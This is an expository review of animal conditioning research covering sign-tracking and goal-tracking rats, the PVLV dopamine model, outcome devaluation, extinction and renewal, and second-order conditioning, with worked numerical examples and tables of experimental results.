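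On that reading, a cue's value changes only when dopamine signals that something was better or worse than expected. If the world became entirely predictable, the amygdala would stop learning about the cue, and the cue would keep its value.

### Five trials

A simplified example shows how the two systems interact. It has one cue, food worth 1 on every trial and no opposed units. It also assumes that the LV system learns only in proportion to the dopamine at the food, which is $1 - P$. The LV system has a learning rate of 0.5 and the PV system has a slower rate of 0.2:

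$$\Delta L = 0.5\,(1-P)(1-L) \qquad\qquad \Delta P = 0.2\,(1-P)$$

The burst at the cue equals $L$, the cue's learned value. The table gives the values at the start of each trial and the dopamine they produce during it.

| Trial | Expectation of food, $P$ | Dopamine at the cue, $L$ | Dopamine at the food, $1-P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
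| 4 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

On the third trial, the cue and the food both cause strong bursts. In the simplest TD model, the cue's value determines both responses, so if that value is 0.7, the burst at the cue is 0.7 and the burst at the food is only 0.3. Recordings show a long period in which dopamine cells respond strongly to both, and PVLV predicts this because two separate systems produce the responses. TD models can also produce an overlap, but only with additions such as the fading trace.

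The PV system has to learn more slowly than the LV system, because its learning removes the dopamine that the LV system needs. If the PV system learns too quickly, the cue can stop gaining value too early. With the rates in the table, the cue's value settles at about 0.95. If we swap the rates, so that the PV system learns at 0.5 and the LV system at 0.2, it settles at only about 0.35. The food is equally good and the cue equally reliable in both cases, so the value a predictor gains can depend on the learning rates and not only on how well it predicts reward.

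Mollick and colleagues also predict from this order of events that a cue can reinforce new actions fairly early in training, before the animal expects food strongly enough for a missing pellet to cause a large pause in dopamine.

### Simulating sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Flagel and colleagues found that the dopamine response shifted from the food to the lever in sign-trackers, while the food continued to trigger dopamine release in goal-trackers. Mollick and colleagues suggest that the two types of rat differ in how they handle the delay between cue and food.

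PVLV's explanation starts from recordings in monkeys by Fiorillo and colleagues (2008), who varied the delay between a cue and a reward. With delays of more than a few seconds, the cue still triggered a burst, though a somewhat smaller one, and the response to the reward hardly faded, even after long training. In PVLV, this happens because the timing signal from the cortex becomes less precise as the wait gets longer, so the PV system can't cancel the burst to the reward at the right moment. The LV system is less affected because the cue stays on until the reward comes. The delay in Flagel and colleagues' experiment was about eight seconds, long enough for this effect to matter.

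Simulation 1d reproduces the dopamine patterns of the two types by changing two settings.

| Setting | Sign-trackers | Goal-trackers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the timing signal that reaches the patch cells | Higher | Lower | Sign-trackers cancel more of the burst at the food |
| Strength of the cue's connections to the matrix cells | Higher | Lower | Sign-trackers have a larger burst at the cue |

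The simulated patterns resemble the real ones, but this is weak evidence for the explanation, because the model's settings could be adjusted and there were only two patterns to match. Lesaint and colleagues' model passed a harder test, because they had fitted it only to the rats' behaviour. Mollick and colleagues offer some independent support. Fiorillo's two monkeys differed noticeably in how much delay affected their dopamine responses, so this effect may well vary between individuals. Sign-trackers also seem to have more of the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears away released dopamine, in the ventral striatum. Mollick and colleagues predict that blocking the transporter there would reduce sign-tracking.

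The simulation produces dopamine signals but no behaviour, so it can't show that a larger burst at the cue would make an animal go to the cue. In contrast, Lesaint and colleagues' simulated rats had to choose between the lever and the food tray.

The settings also conflict with Mollick and colleagues' claim elsewhere in the paper that the LV system is critical for sign-tracking and the PV system for goal-tracking. We would then expect goal-trackers to have the better PV system. In the simulation, however, sign-trackers have the more precise timing signal, so their PV system cancels the response to food more effectively. The amygdala, which is supposed to be critical for sign-tracking, has the same settings in both types. The larger burst at the cue comes from the matrix cells in the ventral striatum, which Mollick and colleagues admit do not fit neatly into either system.

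Part of the conflict may be only apparent. They suggest that bursts at the food help to train responses such as going to the food cup. A rat with a weak PV system would keep having those bursts and might keep strengthening its visits to the cup. But goal-tracking would then result from a PV system that works badly, which is different from depending on the PV system. Flagel and colleagues' drug experiment also counts against the suggestion, though Roughley and Killcross's results cast some doubt on that experiment.

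PVLV and Lesaint's model explain the goal-trackers' persistent response to food differently. In Lesaint's model, the rat lowers its estimate of the tray's value when it finds the tray empty between trials. In PVLV, the rat can't predict precisely when the food will come. An experimenter could test these explanations by shortening the time the lever is out without changing the interval between trials. If PVLV is right, goal-trackers should then stop responding to the food as if it were a surprise.

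### Damage to the central amygdala

If the central amygdala triggers the burst at the cue, and that burst teaches the animal to approach, damage to the central amygdala should reduce sign-tracking. O'Reilly and colleagues reasoned that the burst at the food comes too late to reinforce movements towards the cue. They cite Parkinson, Robbins and Everitt (2000), who found that damage to the central amygdala severely impaired animals' ability to learn autoshaped approach. When Cardinal and colleagues (2002) damaged the same area in rats that had already learned to approach, the rats continued to do so. O'Reilly and colleagues also cite an experiment in which cutting the link between the central amygdala and a group of dopamine cells stopped animals from learning responses to a cue but not to food.

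These results fit PVLV well, but they were already known when O'Reilly's group published the model, so they don't test a new prediction. Mollick and colleagues later predicted more specifically, but did not test, that damage to the central amygdala should make sign-trackers and goal-trackers behave more alike, mainly by reducing the sign-trackers' interest in the cue. A proper test would damage the central amygdala before any training, in rats that researchers could sort into types in advance, such as Flagel's two bred lines.

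A negative result might not refute the model. In Simulation 1d, sign-trackers get their extra dopamine at the cue through the matrix cells, so a rat without a working central amygdala might still get some of its dopamine burst by that route. But a negative result would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the LV system in the amygdala is critical for sign-tracking.

It is also unclear how the dopamine burst at the cue would teach a rat to approach. Dopamine strengthens connections that were active shortly before it arrives. The burst comes within a fraction of a second of the lever's appearance, before the rat runs to it, so it could reinforce looking towards the place where the lever comes out, but not the run or the bite on the same trial. PVLV may need an additional assumption, for instance that the rat gets further bursts as it moves closer and the lever looks larger.

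Cardinal and colleagues' result is also hard to reconcile with Saunders and Robinson's finding that trained sign-trackers still needed dopamine to act on what they had learned. If the central amygdala were the main source of the dopamine burst at the cue, damaging it after training should have had an effect similar to blocking dopamine. Perhaps the matrix cells or some other route can trigger the burst once the rat has learned. Or perhaps approach in a trained rat requires only a steady background level of dopamine, which the drug would block and the damage would leave intact. In that case, the burst would help give the cue its value, but a trained rat wouldn't need the burst to be attracted to the cue.

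## Does a cue keep its value when the reward is no longer wanted?

A rat learns a lever's value while it is hungry and likes the food. In outcome devaluation, the third of the four tests, experimenters either use illness to make the rat dislike the food or feed the rat until it is full. They then present the lever again without food.

### Food that has made the rat ill

Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola gave this test to 48 rats in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015). In training, a lever came out for eight seconds before each drop of sugar solution. Half the rats then drank the solution in their home cages and immediately received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The other half had the drink and the lithium on different days. One pairing put many rats off the solution completely, at least in the home cage. But when the lever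 next appeared, they touched it more often than during training, though they tended to visit the tray less. Morrison and colleagues concluded that sign-tracking does not depend on a representation of the reward.

The experiment included few strong sign-trackers. The researchers divided the rats at the median score of −0.466, so many of their "sign-trackers" would have been intermediates by Meyer and colleagues' cut-offs. The extra lever contact came mainly from the goal-trackers, which may have turned to the lever because they had stopped visiting the tray. The sign-tracking half did not significantly change its lever contact or tray visits.

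Other researchers found that sign-tracking does fall when the reward is no longer wanted. *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner* (Amaya, Stott and Smith, 2020) describes an experiment by Derman and colleagues (2018) in which each of two levers came before a different food. After 12 days of training, the rats became ill five times after eating one of the foods, each time inside the test chamber. They then approached that food's lever less than the other one. In a second experiment, with one rewarded lever and one unrewarded lever, sign-tracking fell by about 75%.

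Amaya and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from where the rats became ill. They trained 20 rats with a lever that came before grain pellets. Ten then ate pellets and became ill in the test chamber, and the other ten did so in empty plastic cages elsewhere. This continued until each rat ate no more than one pellet. When the lever returned without food, the rats that had become ill in the test chamber pressed it much less than before, but the other group barely changed.

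The researchers then offered the pellets again in the test chamber. The rats that had become ill elsewhere ate well over half of them, far more than the others did. They had learned to avoid pellets in a plastic cage but still wanted them where the lever was. Their continued approach to the lever is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a rat no longer wants the food. An earlier experiment in the same laboratory had a similar problem. Sign-tracking persisted after three to five rounds of illness in transport boxes, but some of those rats later ate about 45 of 50 pellets in the test chamber.

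Amaya and colleagues also checked that the rats had not come to dislike the chamber itself. Rats that received lithium there without pellets kept sign-tracking. A remaining weakness is that the rats in the chamber needed six or seven rounds of illness to give up the pellets, while the others needed three, so the aversion may just have lasted longer in the chamber group.

*Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* (2023) reports a later experiment consistent with these results. Its researchers had earlier found sign-trackers fairly insensitive to devaluation. This time they used four or five devaluation pairings in the test chamber, and both sign-tracking and goal-tracking fell sharply.

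| Experiment | Pairings with illness | Place | Sign-tracking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | 1 | Home cage | Did not fall |
| Derman and colleagues | 5 | Test chamber | Fell by about 75% |
| Amaya and colleagues, first group | 6–7 | Test chamber | Fell |
| Amaya and colleagues, second group | 3 | Plastic cage | Barely changed |
| *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling* | 4–5 | Test chamber | Fell sharply |

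The place and number of pairings vary together in the table, so we can't say how much each contributes. But sign-tracking fell in every experiment that used several pairings in the test chamber. We would expect this if the rats approached the lever at least partly because they expected food they wanted. They usually still approach it to some extent, perhaps out of habit or perhaps because they still want the food a little.

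### Are sign-trackers less flexible?

Sign-tracking may still be harder to change than goal-tracking when the reward is devalued. *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* (2020) reports that devaluation reduced goal-tracking in adult rats but not sign-tracking. *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling* notes that even weak forms of devaluation reduce goal-tracking. Derman and colleagues couldn't compare the two because they had no goal-trackers, as *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* points out.

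The difference may come from the rats more than from the lever. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (2015), rats first learned that a light came before food, then became ill after eating the food. The researchers tested them with a lever only later. The rats that turned out to be sign-trackers had not reduced their visits to the food cup when the light came on, although they had learned to avoid the food as well as the others had. Because they had been going to the food cup rather than the light, attraction to a cue does not explain their persistence. They may have been slower to apply what they had learned about the food in the home cage, where both rounds of illness took place, to a new situation.

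Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, used fullness instead of illness to devalue the pellets. For an hour before the test, rats ate either the pellets that the lever predicted or ordinary chow, so all of them were full but only some were tired of the pellets. After five training sessions, which food they had eaten made no difference to the sign-trackers. After 17 sessions, sign-trackers approached the lever less if they had filled up on pellets. This is the opposite of what we would expect if approaching the lever were a habit, because long training usually makes an action less sensitive to the value of its outcome.

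In a second experiment, after equally long training, Keefer and colleagues paired the pellets with illness twice in the home cage. The sign-trackers did not reduce their responses. They suggest that these rats can respond to their present bodily state but have trouble inferring that a food has become bad. To make that inference, a rat has to remember an illness from days earlier in a different place and apply it to the lever, whereas a rat tested straight after a large meal can rely on how it feels at the time.

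Several hours after an animal fills up on a food, where it ate can also affect whether it works less for that food. *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation* tested rats that pressed levers to earn food. Up to two hours after filling up on one food, the rats pressed less for it. After five hours they still ate less of it, but they pressed less only if they had filled up in the test chamber.

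A 2025 experiment makes the difference between the types of rat less certain. In *Dorsomedial Striatum (DMS) CB1R Signaling Promotes Pavlovian Devaluation Sensitivity*, goal-trackers and intermediates given a dummy injection responded less after devaluation ($P = 0.029$), while the sign-trackers showed only a trend ($P = 0.051$). Results this close are hardly evidence that the groups differ. According to the same paper, earlier studies found male rats more sensitive to devaluation than females. The Morrison, Amaya and Keefer studies all used only males.

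### From disgust to desire

Devaluation experiments test whether a cue loses its attraction when the animal stops wanting the reward. Robinson and Berridge (2013) did the reverse and made rats want something they had always found disgusting. Byrnes describes the experiment in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* (2024). A small lever came out of the wall for eight seconds while a sound played, and then a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats, which had never lacked salt, came to avoid the lever, and one kept as far from it as the cage allowed.

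The experimenters then injected the rats with two chemicals that produce a strong craving for salt. When the lever next appeared, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. Every previous experience with the lever had been unpleasant, so rats relying only on past rewards would have stayed away. They must have combined what the lever predicted with what their bodies now needed.

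Byrnes explains this with two kinds of learned prediction. The first estimates how good or bad a thought is overall, and he treats it as the brain's critic, the part that evaluates situations and plans. The second predicts particular bodily events, such as the taste of salt. On his account, the lever led the rats' brains to predict salt both before and after the injection, but the injection changed how the Steering Subsystem, the innate part of the brain, responded to that prediction. The Steering Subsystem treats a prediction of salt as bad when the rat has enough salt and good when the rat needs it.

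Byrnes also acknowledges that the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty feed, and that their critic may have generalised from those meals. He thinks this is less likely than his main explanation but worth checking. If his main explanation is right, the switch from disgust to desire comes from innate wiring, which the programmer of a brain-like AGI would have to supply.

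### Three ways to store value

These experiments suggest that the answer depends on what the brain has stored. Suppose the lever has a pull of 0.9 on a hungry rat, and the rat's hunger then falls from 1 to 0.

The simplest possibility is that each cue has a single number, like the $V$ of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. That number doesn't depend on hunger, so the cue's pull stays at 0.9 when the animal is no longer hungry.

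Alternatively, the brain could store how strongly the lever predicts food, $E$, and multiply it by the current drive, $d$:

$$\text{pull} = E \times d$$

With $E$ at 0.9, the pull falls from 0.9 to 0 as soon as the rat is no longer hungry, and it returns when the rat is hungry again. Meyer and colleagues similarly describe sign-tracking as the product of the cue's learned incentive value and the animal's drive state. To cover the salt experiment, we can replace $d$ with the present worth of the reward, which might be −1 for a rat with plenty of salt and 1 for a rat that craves it. The same stored link then takes the pull from −0.9 to 0.9 with no new learning.

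The third possibility is that a cue gets its value from another cue rather than directly from the reward. Suppose a light has often come on before the lever appears, but never directly before food. If the light takes on 90% of the lever's training pull of 0.9, its value is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The brain stores this as a plain number, so when the hunger goes, the lever loses its pull but the light does not.

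| What the brain stores | Pull at hunger 1 | Pull at hunger 0 | What it takes to change the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for the lever | 0.9 | 0.9 | Eating the food after the lever when not hungry |
| A link from lever to food, multiplied by hunger | 0.9 | 0 | Only a change in hunger |
| A number for the light, copied from the lever | 0.81 | 0.81 | Seeing the light and then the lever when not hungry |

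The single number and the value at one remove would both persist after the need had passed, but not forever. A system that stores single numbers can readjust through experience, as *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration* stresses. With a learning rate of 0.1, the lever's value would halve in about seven trials if a rat kept eating food it didn't want. But when the rat was hungry again the next morning, that value would be too low, because the rat had learned it while full.

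A system that multiplies a cue's value by hunger handles fullness more easily than illness, because an ill rat soon gets hungry again. The rat will then approach the lever less only if its brain also records that this particular food has become bad and uses that record in the test chamber. Multiplying by hunger could explain why Keefer and colleagues' sign-trackers responded to fullness but not to illness. However, the drive would have to be something like an appetite for those pellets rather than ordinary hunger, since the rats in both conditions were full.

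An animal doesn't have to store a separate value for a cue that predicts the reward only through another cue. A light might bring the lever to mind, and the lever might bring the food to mind. The animal's response to the light would then depend on hunger too. Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, found this kind of dependence. In preconditioning, the second cue has no value when the two cues occur together, so the first can't copy value from it. An animal that later responds to the first cue probably does so because the cue brings the reward to mind.

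### Cues and actions further from the reward

Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson studied a case in which value does seem to persist after the need has gone. In an experiment Byrnes recounts, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had earlier been given sugar water and pellets while thirsty with no lever or chain present, strongly preferred the lever. The rats apparently had to discover that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty before thirst could affect what they did to get it. Psychologists call this discovery incentive learning.

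In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, rats had to press a lever or pull a chain and then push open a flap to reach food. Rats trained when hungry still pressed the lever often when they were full, but they did not go on to open the flap. Rats trained when full pressed slowly once they were hungry, but they often opened the flap. The same rat's flap opening therefore depended on its present need, while its lever pressing still reflected the value the lever had acquired in training.

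The flap may have smelled of food, which would have reminded the rats of what was behind it. Balleine and colleagues therefore studied the effect more systematically in 1995. They found that experiencing the food in the new bodily state slightly affected actions just before the reward and affected earlier actions more.

Byrnes proposes that predictions of particular bodily events fade quickly with delay and distraction, whereas the critic's general estimate of value extends much further. The Steering Subsystem can respond to hunger or thirst only if it receives a specific prediction of food or drink. It receives one when the rat is near the flap, but at the lever the rat has little more than a stored estimate that pressing is good, much like the number for the light in the table.

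Dickinson had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, then drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt sick only when he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. In a 2026 update, Byrnes admits that he had oversimplified this case. After gagging, Dickinson would probably have felt his stomach turn at the mere idea of watermelon, so some bodily predictions can occur even when the food is not nearby, at least in people.

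Another experiment by Dickinson, done with Nicholas in 1983, seems at first to contradict Byrnes's account. Rats received both salt water and plain water, earning one by pressing a lever and getting the other without pressing. When the experimenters later made the rats crave salt, the rats pressed the lever more, although they had never tasted salt while craving it. But those that had earned plain water pressed just as much as those that had earned salt water. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself had come to predict salt, that the craving made this prediction exciting, and that the lever gave the rats something to do.

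If specific predictions fade with distance, an agent that plans far ahead will value distant steps mostly from stored estimates, and it may pursue a step after the need behind it has gone. Balleine's rats stopped near the food, when they no longer wanted to open the flap, but an agent that valued a step for its own sake would have no reason to stop there.

### Where does PVLV fit?

The 2007 version of PVLV stores a single learned value for each cue, so a lever would still attract a rat that was no longer hungry. If the rat ate while full, the food would provide no primary reward, and the lever's value would fall as it does when expected food doesn't arrive.

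The 2020 version has separate units for different rewards, so it contains the link between lever and food that the second scheme needs. If the model multiplied each unit's output by the matching drive before adding the outputs together, a change in hunger would immediately change the lever's effect. If a light preceded the lever, the model's learning rule would strengthen the light's own connection to the food unit when the lever activated that unit, so the light should also lose its effect when the hunger goes. With this addition, PVLV would need another explanation for Balleine's results, perhaps that earlier dopamine bursts had strengthened the action of pressing.

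Byrnes objects that PVLV can't handle a reward that is good or bad depending on the state of the body. The model fixes in advance how dopamine trains its reward units and its punishment units. But salivating in expectation of salt is a good sign in a rat that needs salt and a bad sign in one that has had too much. If very salty water had only ever disgusted the rat, the lever would activate a punishment unit and suppress dopamine, even after the rat began to crave salt. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem must come between the amygdala's predictions and the dopamine cells to determine whether the expected event is now good.

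Mollick replied to Byrnes that information about bodily state can reach the ventral striatum in her model through the hypothalamus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Byrnes still believes the learning would go wrong. The route Mollick describes would let an agent learn from experience that salt is good when it lacks salt, which would explain incentive learning. But Robinson and Berridge's rats had never tasted salt while lacking it. To reproduce their behaviour, the model would need the signal about bodily state to reverse the value of expected salt without training, and the route alone doesn't explain how it could.

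MOTIVATOR ("Matching Objects To Internal VAlues Triggers Option Revaluations"), a model by Stephen Grossberg and colleagues, builds in the influence of bodily needs. In the model, the hypothalamus sends signals about needs such as hunger to the amygdala, which combines them with what the animal has learned about the cue. When the hunger signal falls, the cue's value falls automatically. Byrnes accepts that his objection to PVLV does not seem to apply here.

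Byrnes worries that MOTIVATOR gives an animal's present state too much influence. If a calm animal sees a red light that has always preceded a shock, its amygdala should override the signals of calm from its hypothalamus. Byrnes suspects that the model's way of matching signals would let the calm prevail, though he says he may have misunderstood the model. Automatic revaluation also doesn't explain why Balleine's rats, when full, pressed the lever but left the flap shut. If every cue lost its value as soon as the hunger had gone, they would have had no reason to press the lever.

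## Does a cue keep its value when the reward stops coming?

In extinction, the animal still wants the food but no longer gets it. A lever whose value has been extinguished can regain it with little or no new training, unlike a lever the rat has never seen. The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict this difference because it models extinction as training in reverse, which would leave the two levers the same.

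### How the value comes back

Animals usually relearn an extinguished cue faster than they first learned it. Ricker and Bouton (1996) found this in rats' visits to a food tray. Mollick and colleagues review several other ways an extinguished response returns. It often recovers in part when the animal goes back to the same cage after a break (spontaneous recovery). A single unexpected delivery of food can restore it almost completely, even though the food doesn't follow the cue (reinstatement). It also returns when the cue appears in a different place from where extinction happened (renewal).

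Experiments on renewal use up to three different chambers. The table shows the pattern in data from Corcoran and colleagues (2005).

| Training | Extinction | Test | Did the response return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber A | Chamber B | Chamber B | No |
| Chamber A | Chamber B | Chamber A | Yes |
| Chamber A | Chamber B | Chamber C | Yes |
| Chamber A | Chamber A | Chamber B | Yes |

Responding returns mainly because the animal has left the chamber where the reward stopped. An animal tested in chamber A might also respond because the cue used to bring food there, but that can't explain the last two rows, where the animal has never met the cue in the test chamber. The training chamber does seem to have a smaller effect, since responding usually returns most strongly there and most weakly in the arrangement in the last row.

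Extinction must therefore involve more than erasing what the animal learned, though it might still erase some of it. Ricker and Bouton found that relearning is fast after long training and slow after long extinction. The slow relearning could mean either that the old learning eventually weakens or that whatever suppresses it keeps getting stronger.

### Extinction in PVLV

In the 2020 version of PVLV, the pause in dopamine at a missed reward strengthens opposing units, which represent evidence against that reward. These units then suppress the ones that the cue originally trained. Learning from a missing reward is hard because many possible rewards are absent at any moment. In the model, the opposing units therefore learn only about rewards that the animal currently expects, so a rat that doesn't get its expected food doesn't also learn that there is no water.

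Simulation 2a trains the model on a cue, extinguishes the cue and then retrains the model on it. Extinction takes slightly longer than the original training because the opposing units must overcome units that are already strong. Retraining is faster than either. The cue's original connections are still largely intact at the end of extinction.

Suppose a cue's value is $A - E$, where $A$ is the evidence for food and $E$ is the evidence against it. Each rewarded trial moves $A$ 20% of the remaining distance towards 1, so a new cue needs eight trials to reach a value above 0.8. After extinction, $A$ is still 1, but $E$ is also 1, so the value is zero. If each rewarded trial now halves $E$, the value passes 0.8 in three trials.

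The example also shows a weakness in the simulation, which is that relearning is fast mainly because of learning rates that Mollick and colleagues chose. Rewarded trials weaken $E$ faster than they originally built up $A$. If $E$ fell by only 20% per trial, relearning would take eight trials too, even though the old connections had survived. Suppression between the two sets of units also speeds up relearning in the full model, but Mollick and colleagues consider it less important than the learning rates.

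Simulation 2b reproduces the pattern in the table. The units for food receive input from the cue wherever the animal is, but the opposing units receive an input that represents the cue in the extinction chamber. In that chamber, both sets are active and the cue has little effect. In any other chamber, the opposing units don't receive that input, so the cue's original value returns at once.

This result follows almost directly from how Mollick and colleagues wired the model, so the simulation is only as convincing as the wiring. They based the wiring on recordings from a study of fear by Herry and colleagues (2008), who found one set of cells in the amygdala that became active during fear training and another that became active during extinction. Only the extinction cells received input from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps tie extinction to its context. But the fear-training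 cells received input from the hippocampus, which also carries information about places. Mollick and colleagues left this input out of the model and call the omission an intentional oversimplification. They suggest that a weak connection of this kind could explain why responses return most strongly in the original chamber.

They did not simulate reinstatement, but they speculate that unexpected food might bring back the expectation of food that the animal had during training, and that this reminder could outweigh the memory of extinction. The free food usually has to come in the chamber where the animal later meets the cue, which suggests that the animal also links the chamber with food.

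Another theory, by Redish and colleagues (2007), reaches a similar result without separate brain pathways. When reward repeatedly fails to come, the learner concludes that it is in a new situation and starts a second record for the cue. The original record keeps its value and applies again when the old situation seems to have returned. In both theories, a cue can have no effect when tested in the extinction chamber but still attract the animal elsewhere.

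### Do sign-trackers extinguish more slowly?

*Rats that sign-track are resistant to Pavlovian but not instrumental extinction* (Ahrens, Singer and colleagues, 2016) compared sign-trackers and goal-trackers when food stopped coming. One experiment withheld the pellet after the lever, and others signalled alternating periods with and without reward in the same session. The sign-trackers resisted extinction when the lever had only predicted food, but not when the rats had been earning food by their own actions. This counts against the idea that sign-trackers persist only because they are slow to notice that a reward has gone, since they would then have persisted in both cases.

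Sign-trackers' resistance to extinction is only relative. Townsend and Smith's rats had largely lost interest in the lever after five sessions without food, and even a single session reduced the interest of Saunders and Robinson's sign-trackers. Gillis and Morrison recorded from the nucleus accumbens of three sign-trackers and four goal-trackers during one extinction session. Of 78 neurons, 53 fired more at the cue. In many of these, the response shrank during the session, and in some it was gone by the end. Seventeen of the 53 came from the three sign-trackers, a sample too small to tell whether the brain's response to the lever lasts longer in sign-trackers than in goal-trackers.

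PVLV seems to predict, wrongly, that sign-trackers should extinguish faster than goal-trackers, other things being equal. In Simulation 1d, sign-trackers have the more precise signal for when food is due. They should therefore have larger pauses in dopamine when food fails to come, and those pauses train the opposing units. The settings that explain the rats' dopamine responses therefore don't explain why sign-trackers persist. However, Mollick and colleagues did not simulate extinction in the two types, and other differences between the rats could reverse the prediction.

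Slow extinction can reflect the training schedule as well as the cue's value. Animals usually persist longer if food followed the cue on only some training trials, even though this makes the cue a poorer predictor. An animal used to gaps may reasonably take longer to conclude that food has stopped for good. A later block of trials with food every time doesn't remove this persistence and can even increase it, so the animal has apparently learned that runs without food end.

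### Passing value from one cue to another

In second-order conditioning, an animal learns about a cue that has never come before food, unlike a cue that has been through extinction, which once did. *SSCC TD*, a paper that simulates conditioning, describes the design of an experiment by Holland and Rescorla (1975). Rats first received 84 pairings of a light with two food pellets, then 16 pairings of a click with the light, without food. One comparison group received the clicks and lights at separate times, and another had received the light and food at separate times. If a response to the click appears only in rats that received both pairings, the click must have acquired it through the light.

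The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain why such a click gains value. If the light's value is 1 and no food comes, the error is −1, so the click should come to signal that food is absent. Temporal-difference learning can explain it, because the appearance of a valuable light is already better than what the animal expected.

Rizley and Rescorla (1972) tested what happens to the second cue when the first loses its power, using fear instead of food. Rats learned that one cue came before a shock, and then that a new cue came before the first one. The experimenters then presented the first cue repeatedly without shock until the rats feared it less, but the rats still feared the second cue. When the two cues had instead been paired before any shock, extinguishing the cue later paired with shock did reduce fear of the other. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce,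 Lay and colleagues, 2022) reports that four pairings of the two cues are enough to produce second-order fear.

Rats can learn to fear a noise because it was paired with a light they already fear. In *Second-order conditioning of the conditioned emotional response*, Szakmary (1979) paired a flashing light with shock and then a noise with the light. The noise disrupted these rats' behaviour more than it did in control rats that had heard it with a light they had no reason to fear. This was true even when the control rats had also received shocks without warning, so the difference wasn't just a fear of any strange noise after being shocked.

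Holland and Rescorla found the same independence with food. Extinguishing the rats' response to the light did not reduce their visits to the food cup during the click. Making the food unwanted reduced their response to the light but not to the click, as *Do rats learn conditional independence?* also notes. This conflicts with the 2020 version of PVLV with a term for hunger added, which predicts that the click should lose its effect when the rats no longer want the food.

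### What the second cue is linked to

The click might keep its power because it triggers a response directly, or because it produces a general state of excitement. To find out which, Holland looked at how the rats responded. Rats tend to jerk their heads at sounds that predict food and rear up at lights that predict it. The rats mostly jerked their heads at the click, as they would at a sound that came before food. If the click had taken over the response to the light, they should have reared. Holland concluded that the click was probably linked to the emotional or motivational state that food produces.

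The rats also reared a little at a sound that had come before a light, and this rearing disappeared after the light was extinguished. So the sound probably reminded them of the light as well, but that reminder didn't make them go to the food cup.

The timing of the pairing can affect whether a second cue keeps its power when the original cue is extinguished. Rescorla (1982) presented the two cues either one after the other or at the same time. Both methods gave the second cue about the same power, but after simultaneous pairing, extinguishing the original cue took away the second cue's power too. The usual explanation is that cues presented together become parts of one memory, so the second works by bringing the first to mind. *Cortical Contributions to Higher-Order Conditioning* adds that long experience with the original cue can make the second cue independent of it even after simultaneous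 pairing.

Another possible explanation for Rescorla's result is that the second cue had a value of its own and lost it during extinction. If the original cue reminds the animal of the second one, each extinction trial might also teach the animal that the second cue is followed by nothing. *Associative structure of second-order conditioning in humans* reports two experiments with people that examined this possibility.

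Pigeons are an important exception. In an autoshaping experiment that Gostolupce and colleagues describe, birds learned to peck a white key light that came before grain, and then a blue one that came before the white. Extinguishing the response to the white light disrupted pecking at the blue, even though the lights came one after the other. Gostolupce and colleagues attribute the exception to the similarity of the two cues, since both were lights. They may be right, but pecking a lit key is a standard case of sign-tracking, whereas the clearest cases of independence involve fear and visits to a food cup. The evidence that a cue can keep its value on its own is therefore weakest for the behaviour in which animals most obviously pursue a cue.

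Animals will also work for a second-order cue. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats first had four days of training in which a cue came before sucrose pellets, then learned that a second cue came before the first. They pressed a lever to produce the second cue. Rats trained in the opposite order did not, so the first cue had to have value already when the two were paired. A stronger test for a detached goal would be to extinguish the first cue and then see whether the rats learn to work for the second.

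### How PVLV passes value along

The gate in the 2007 learned value system prevents it from giving value to a new cue that comes only before a trained one. O'Reilly and colleagues proposed that second-order conditioning happens outside this system. The dopamine burst at the trained cue could strengthen a link in the cortex between the two cues, or a direct link between the new cue and a response. The direct link would explain why rats still respond to the new cue after the trained cue has been extinguished. But the new cue could trigger dopamine only through its link to the trained cue, so its dopamine burst should disappear when the trained cue's does.

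The 2020 learning rule has no gate, so a light that comes on before a trained lever can gain its own connection to the food unit. In Simulation 3c, a cue trained this way comes to trigger dopamine although it has never come before food. So after the lever is extinguished, the light should still trigger a dopamine burst in the 2020 version but not in the 2007 version.

The effects of amygdala damage fit both versions. Hatfield and colleagues (1996) found that second-order conditioning needs the basolateral amygdala but not the central amygdala. In the 2007 version, the central amygdala was the part of the learned value system that triggered the burst at a cue, and O'Reilly and colleagues argued that the central amygdala could not support second-order conditioning. Mollick and colleagues added the basolateral amygdala, which can support it.

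### A chain with two links

Suppose a rat has learned to expect food after a lever appears, so the lever's value is 1. The experimenter then turns on a light before the lever three times, without giving food. Between these pairings, the rat gets enough ordinary trials of the lever followed by food to keep the lever's value at 1. Each pairing closes 30% of the gap between the light's value and the lever's, so the light's value rises to 0.30, 0.51 and then 0.66. Next, the experimenter presents the lever alone, without food, until it has no effect.

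The light's remaining value depends on whether it has its own connection to food or only reminds the rat of the lever.

| Stage | Lever | Light with its own connection | Light as a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three light–lever pairings | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| After the lever is extinguished | 0 | 0.66 | 0 |
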